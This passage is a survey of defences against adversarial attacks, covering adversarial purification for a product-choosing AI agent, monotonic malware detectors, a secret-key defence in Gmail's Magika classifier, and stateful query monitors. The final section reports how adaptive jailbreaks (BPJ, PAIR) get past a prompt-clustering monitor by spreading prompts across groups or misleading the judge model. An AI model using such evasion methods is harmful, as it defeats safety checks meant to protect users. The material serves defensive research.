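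CoDefend and DiffPure both reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 0%, but models could use the pictures better after CoDefend. Under one attack on the BLIP-2 model, the share of questions answered correctly was 31.25% without a defence, 46.88% with DiffPure, 62.50% with CoDefend's purifier alone and 65.63% with its purifier and prefix together. These percentages suggest a test of 32 questions. If so, the prefix added one correct answer. In some tests against attacks absent from training, the prefix made the answers worse. On clean pictures, CoDefend lowered a score for caption quality by 4% to 6%, compared with 10% to 17% for DiffPure.

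None of these tests was adaptive. The attacks targeted the undefended models, and Zhu and colleagues report no attempt to attack through the purifier, so the 0% is weak evidence of how the purifier would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for an AI agent choosing products from a web page, including against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence. The attacker visibly altered one product photo but left the product recognisable. With a diffusion purifier, robust accuracy was 87.5% when the attacker didn't know about it and 57.5% when the attacker did. With JPEG compression, robust accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A version of the purifier with more noise still reached 80.8% against the adaptive attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. A better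 attack could lower all these robust accuracy figures.

The same study measured how much a purifier can damage the details an agent needs. Image purifiers often shrink pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, which is usually enough to recognise a cat but not to read a sign. When the agent answered questions about text in photographs, shrinking the photographs lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying them at full size in overlapping tiles lowered it by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 runs, or by 10.8 points with an average of four runs.

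Cleaning only the unimportant parts of an image would avoid most of this loss but give little protection. Attacks limited to the strokes of the letters succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area elsewhere. Purifying only the parts with text reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole photograph, because the agent has to read the same strokes that the attacker alters.

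## Defences that rely on what the attacker cannot do

Some defences rely on what attackers find hard to do. Malware authors can add harmless material to a program much more easily than they can remove the harmful parts. Attackers usually can't see a secret key on a company's servers. If they can't look inside a model, they often have to send it many similar queries before they find an adversarial example. Each of these limits can support a defence, but not for every kind of input.

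### Monotonic malware detectors

A monotonic detector never becomes less suspicious when a feature increases. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed this design for malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. If f is the suspicion score and x and x′ are two feature vectors, the requirement is

$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x) \le f(x')$$

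The guarantee follows in one line. Suppose an attacker turns program z into z′ and can only raise features, so no number in φ(z′) is lower than the same number in φ(z). If the detector flagged z because its score reached the threshold τ, then

$$f(\varphi(z')) \ge f(\varphi(z)) \ge \tau$$

and the detector flags z′ too. The proof sets no limit on how much the attacker adds, whereas the certificates for deleted bytes covered little more than a hundred edits in most tests.

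Suppose two detectors use the same three features, each 0 or 1. The ordinary detector gives them weights of +2, +1.5 and −3 and raises an alarm when the total reaches 1. The monotonic detector can't use negative weights, so it gives the third feature a weight of 0. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 2.5.

| Program | Encrypts many files | Deletes backups | Has a help menu | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
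|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 (alarm) | 3.5 (alarm) |
| Same ransomware, help menu added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 (alarm) |
| Harmless encryption tool | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Simpler ransomware | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 (alarm) | 2 |

Adding a help menu gets the ransomware past the ordinary detector but not the monotonic one. The monotonic detector misses the simpler ransomware, though. Lowering its threshold to 2 would catch that ransomware but also flag the encryption tool. No monotonic detector that uses these three features can flag the simpler ransomware and clear the tool, because the help menu is the only difference between them.

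Incer and colleagues used more than a million Windows programs. Their detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate, a detection rate about 13% lower than that of an unrestricted classifier. Microsoft explains the method on its security blog and says attackers routinely add features of clean files to malware.

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) built monotonic detectors by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. They tested two malware detectors, MalConv and a simpler one that looks for particular six-byte sequences, as well as two spam filters. The attacker knew each model completely but could only add material.

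| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, monotonic | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

The 0.6% for MalConv should have been zero. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value, which the network had learned to treat as slightly suspicious. Bytes added to a file replaced padding, so the attacker unintentionally removed a suspicious feature. Random bytes had the same effect. The weights satisfied the requirement, but the proof also assumes that adding bytes removes no features from the input.

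The guarantee also excludes packing, in which malware authors compress or encrypt a program to hide its suspicious parts. A detector that monitors the program as it runs can still observe much of what packing hides. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same rule to execution logs, where new lines can only raise the probability that a file is malicious. Adding harmless-looking activity therefore can't hide an attack, and the detector never withdraws an alarm as the log grows. This suits the attacks on API-call traces that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, which could only add calls.

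### What the guarantee requires of the features

A monotonic classifier gives no guarantee if the attacker can lower the values of its features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of byte histograms. If a tenth of a file's bytes have a certain value, an attacker can lower that share to a twentieth by adding other bytes until the file is twice as long, without removing anything.

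Sometimes a different feature solves the problem. For example, an attacker may be able to replace one API call with an equivalent one, which lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so a monotonic detector can safely use it instead of the separate counts.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one on suitable features. "Robust" here means that no change available to the attacker can turn a verdict of "malicious" into "harmless". The robust detector's verdict can therefore serve as a new feature, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, that the attacker can't lower. A monotonic detector that uses this feature gives the same verdicts as the original. (The published proof uses scores and assumes that the attacker can't lower them at all, which is more than robustness requires. Using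 the verdict avoids the extra assumption.) So monotonic detectors are not inherently weaker than other robust detectors. But the construction needs a robust detector to start from, so it doesn't help a defender find the features.

The researchers collected 1,033 adversarial examples and kept only the EMBER features that the attacks never lowered. They also chose 40 features by hand and developed ERDALT, a network that learns combinations of features that the known attacks can't lower. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files. The table gives the area under the ROC curve and the share of files that the detector caught under all eight attacks. All the detectors except the one in the last row are built from many small decision trees.

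| Features | Detector | Area under the curve | Files still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EMBER features | Ordinary | 97.5 | 75.0% |
| All EMBER features | Monotonic | 92.7 | 73.5% |
| EMBER features never lowered | Ordinary | 93.8 | 100% |
| EMBER features never lowered | Monotonic | 86.7 | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3 | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic | 76.2 | 100% |
| Learned combinations (ERDALT) | Monotonic network | 93.0 | 96.0% |

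With all the EMBER features, the monotonic detector was no more robust than the ordinary one. Choosing better features made both kinds robust in this test, and the ordinary detectors remained much more accurate. But the attacks used only the detectors' outputs and were limited to 60 seconds each, so an attacker with more time might still evade the ordinary detectors. The monotonic detectors are provably robust if attackers can't lower their features. For the EMBER features that were never lowered, the only evidence that attackers can't lower them is that 1,033 examples didn't. The hand-picked features were chosen to be hard to change without the malware's source code, but the malware's author has that code.

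### Images, spam and prompts

Images have no one-way change of this kind. An attacker can brighten or darken a pixel with equal ease, and a small change in either direction leaves the picture looking the same. A detector that used only features the attacker can't lower would therefore have to ignore every pixel. Image classifiers also should avoid errors in both directions, such as confusing cats with dogs, whereas a malware author gains only if a malicious file looks harmless. Evidence that an image shows a cat is also evidence that it doesn't show a dog.

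Fleshman and colleagues tried non-negative weights on images anyway, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. This made it harder to cause high-confidence errors but easier to cause low-confidence ones. They tested a fairly weak attack and acknowledge that PGD defeats the defence.

Spam is closer to malware. Spammers have long added words that are common in ordinary email, and seven such words per message were enough to get all the spam in the 2006 collection past the ordinary filter. The monotonic filter stopped this attack completely. But spammers can still try rewriting the message, which takes more work than adding words but is possible because an email has no code that must stay in place for it to work.

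For prompts, erase-and-check gives a one-way guarantee against added text. This kind of guarantee can cause harmless requests to be flagged, because added words can make an alarming request harmless. It also doesn't cover rewording.

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) put monotonic parts inside a language model instead (*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*). They constrained the layers that process each word's vector separately. They left the attention layers, which combine information from different words, unconstrained so that the model could still handle negation. In tests on a small summarisation model, the attack success rate fell from about 69% to 19%. An attack counted as successful if it lowered a standard summary-quality score by more than 10%, which is very different from a jailbreak.

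Cooper and colleagues claim no guarantee for the whole model. They attribute the improvement to smaller gradients, which weaken attacks that rely on them. Several image defences looked robust for that reason until someone attacked them another way, so the 19% may be too low.

### A secret key in Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help identify each attachment's type, so that it can send PDFs, for example, to a scanner for PDF malware. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that isn't looking for the right kind of malware. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked and then strengthened this classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

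Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail used the same parameters, so an attacker could compute the exact gradients of Gmail's model. The researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents, by changing 13 bytes in places that the file format ignores. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF through the whole system to their own account, though they had to get past other checks as well.

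Google could keep the deployed model secret, but an attacker can train imitations of it and look for changes that fool them all. The researchers tried several ways of making the secret model differ from the public one:

- Retraining the same design from a different random start reduced the success of ten-byte changes from 90% to 35% if the attacker had one imitation. With more imitations, the attack became almost as effective as before.
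- Reading bytes from secret positions in the file worked better, but an attacker with enough imitations still succeeded more than 90% of the time.
- Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered succeeded almost every time.

The defence that worked best scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before a neural network classifies them. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common encryption method that mixes 16 bytes at a time over several rounds. The defence uses only one round, because full encryption would make the file look random and leave the network nothing to learn from. With a fixed key, the same 16 bytes always give the same scrambled result, so a network trained on scrambled files can still learn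 patterns typical of a PDF. An attacker without the key can't tell how changing the file will affect what the network reads.

To test this, the researchers took the role of an attacker who knew the method but not the key, and trained 512 imitations with other keys. Even when they changed 50 bytes, only 20% of attacks succeeded. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file and has little effect on accuracy. Google has deployed it in Gmail.

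The figures before and after the defence describe different attackers. The attacker who needed 13 bytes had the exact model, while the one who changed 50 had only imitations, so part of the improvement comes from keeping the model secret. A malware author also doesn't have to stop at 50 bytes, since many common formats leave more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes changeable. With enough changes, even random ones sometimes fool the defended model. An attacker could also get past the defence by obtaining the key or by sending the deployed system a very large number of test files.

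Secrecy is possible with any kind of input, but the model must still work on scrambled data. Nasr and colleagues think the defence works for identifying file types because the types differ so much. They warn that it could make a model much less useful on harder tasks with subtler patterns. Even for file types, accuracy fell considerably when they used more rounds of AES. Telling a malicious PDF from a harmless one is probably one of these harder tasks, and the defence is even less likely to suit a chatbot, which depends on the exact wording of a request.

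### Monitoring queries for images

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers has to search by trial and error. On images, this usually takes thousands of queries, most of them slight variations on one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting the search by comparing each query with earlier ones. The paper also described how an attacker could evade this defence by disguising the queries.

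Blacklight, introduced by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) in a paper of the same name, made the comparison fast enough for large services. It works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes tend to disappear.
2. Take short overlapping stretches of the rounded values and convert each one into a code with a one-way function, which nobody can practically reverse.
3. Keep 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint.
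4. Reject the image if its fingerprint shares more than about half its codes with that of any earlier query, whichever account sent it.

If an attacker changes ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and each stretch is 20 values long, at most 200 of the 3,053 stretches change, so most of the fingerprint should stay the same.

In the first tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and reduced their success rate to 0%. Its developers later adapted it to text by using word vectors in place of pixel values. Three attacks that had fooled a film-review classifier 86% to 100% of the time now failed every time, because Blacklight detected each attack by its second query. It wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary reviews. But these attacks were not designed to avoid the monitoring.

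In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed that adaptive attacks could defeat Blacklight and three other monitors on images and malware. Each rejection helps the attacker estimate how similar queries can be before the monitor rejects them. Against Blacklight, the best attack's success rate rose from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and to 100% on ImageNet. Making Blacklight stricter did not stop the attacks, and the researchers estimated that the extra queries would cost an attacker $1 to $18.

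A monitor for malware, which converts programs into images, did even worse. One standard attack succeeded 91% of the time without adapting, and the best adaptive attacks reached 100%. But these attacks changed the image directly, so the result doesn't show that any altered program would have run. A monitor is also of little use if attackers can run a copy of the detector on their own computers, because the defender never sees those queries.

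Papers on newer monitors for images report better results. *AdvQDet* (2024) needed no more than three queries on average to detect versions of six attacks that used the 2023 method, and it reduced their success to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting graph. It also reports resisting the 2023 method.

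Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also point out that fast comparisons such as Blacklight's only approximate the similarity the defender cares about, so an attacker can send similar queries that the monitor doesn't recognise as similar. They evaded Blacklight this way without the many test queries that the 2023 method needs.

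Their own monitor adds secret randomness to the comparison and checks how the model's answers change over time. An attacker chooses queries based on the model's earlier answers. Frames from a security camera may look alike, but the model's answers to them shouldn't show that kind of dependence. The monitor detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with up to 42% for other recent monitors. It also withstood the 2023 method, but that method was not designed for these newer monitors. A 6% false-alarm rate would still produce many false alarms on a busy service.

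### Monitoring queries for prompts

Similarity is harder to define for prompts than for images. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original picture, so the queries used to find it tend to be close to each other. An attacker can reword a jailbreak freely, so the monitor has to compare meanings. Ordinary users also often send similar requests, for instance when many students ask about the same homework. Similarity alone is therefore not suspicious, and the monitor also has to judge whether a group of similar prompts is harmful.

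Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (November 2026) tested such a monitor in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. The monitor converts each prompt into a vector and groups it with earlier prompts whose vectors point in a similar direction. Once a group has five members, a language model classifies it as an attack or not, based on a sample of its prompts. If the group is classified as an attack, the monitor blocks it and every later prompt that joins it. A separate filter checks each prompt individually.

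The researchers tested PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an attack in which the attacker sees only whether the defence blocked each prompt. The table gives the share of 35 harmful requests for which an attack got past the defence. One adaptive version spreads its prompts across many groups, and the other misleads the language model that judges the groups.

| Attack | Filter alone | Filter and monitor | Adaptive, spreading prompts | Adaptive, misleading the judge |
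|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Like Blacklight on images, the monitor works well against attackers who don't know about it but fails against those who do. In the main test of spreading prompts, the attacker knew how the monitor grouped them. But BPJ also succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker used a different model to estimate these groups.

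Sabolić and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the defence let the harmful request through. They did not check the answers, so some of these jailbreaks might produce answers too poor to be useful. The defences used general-purpose language models, and filters trained for the task might do better.

The monitor blocked 3.5% of ordinary prompts, ten times as many as the filter alone. An attacker could make this worse by mixing harmful requests with ordinary questions on one topic until the monitor blocked the whole group. With 250 prompts, 0.1% of all traffic, this raised the share of ordinary prompts blocked by 5.2 percentage points. Blacklight's rule of treating similar queries as suspicious causes few false alarms on images because ordinary users rarely send near-identical pictures. With prompts, the same rule lets an attacker deny other people the service.
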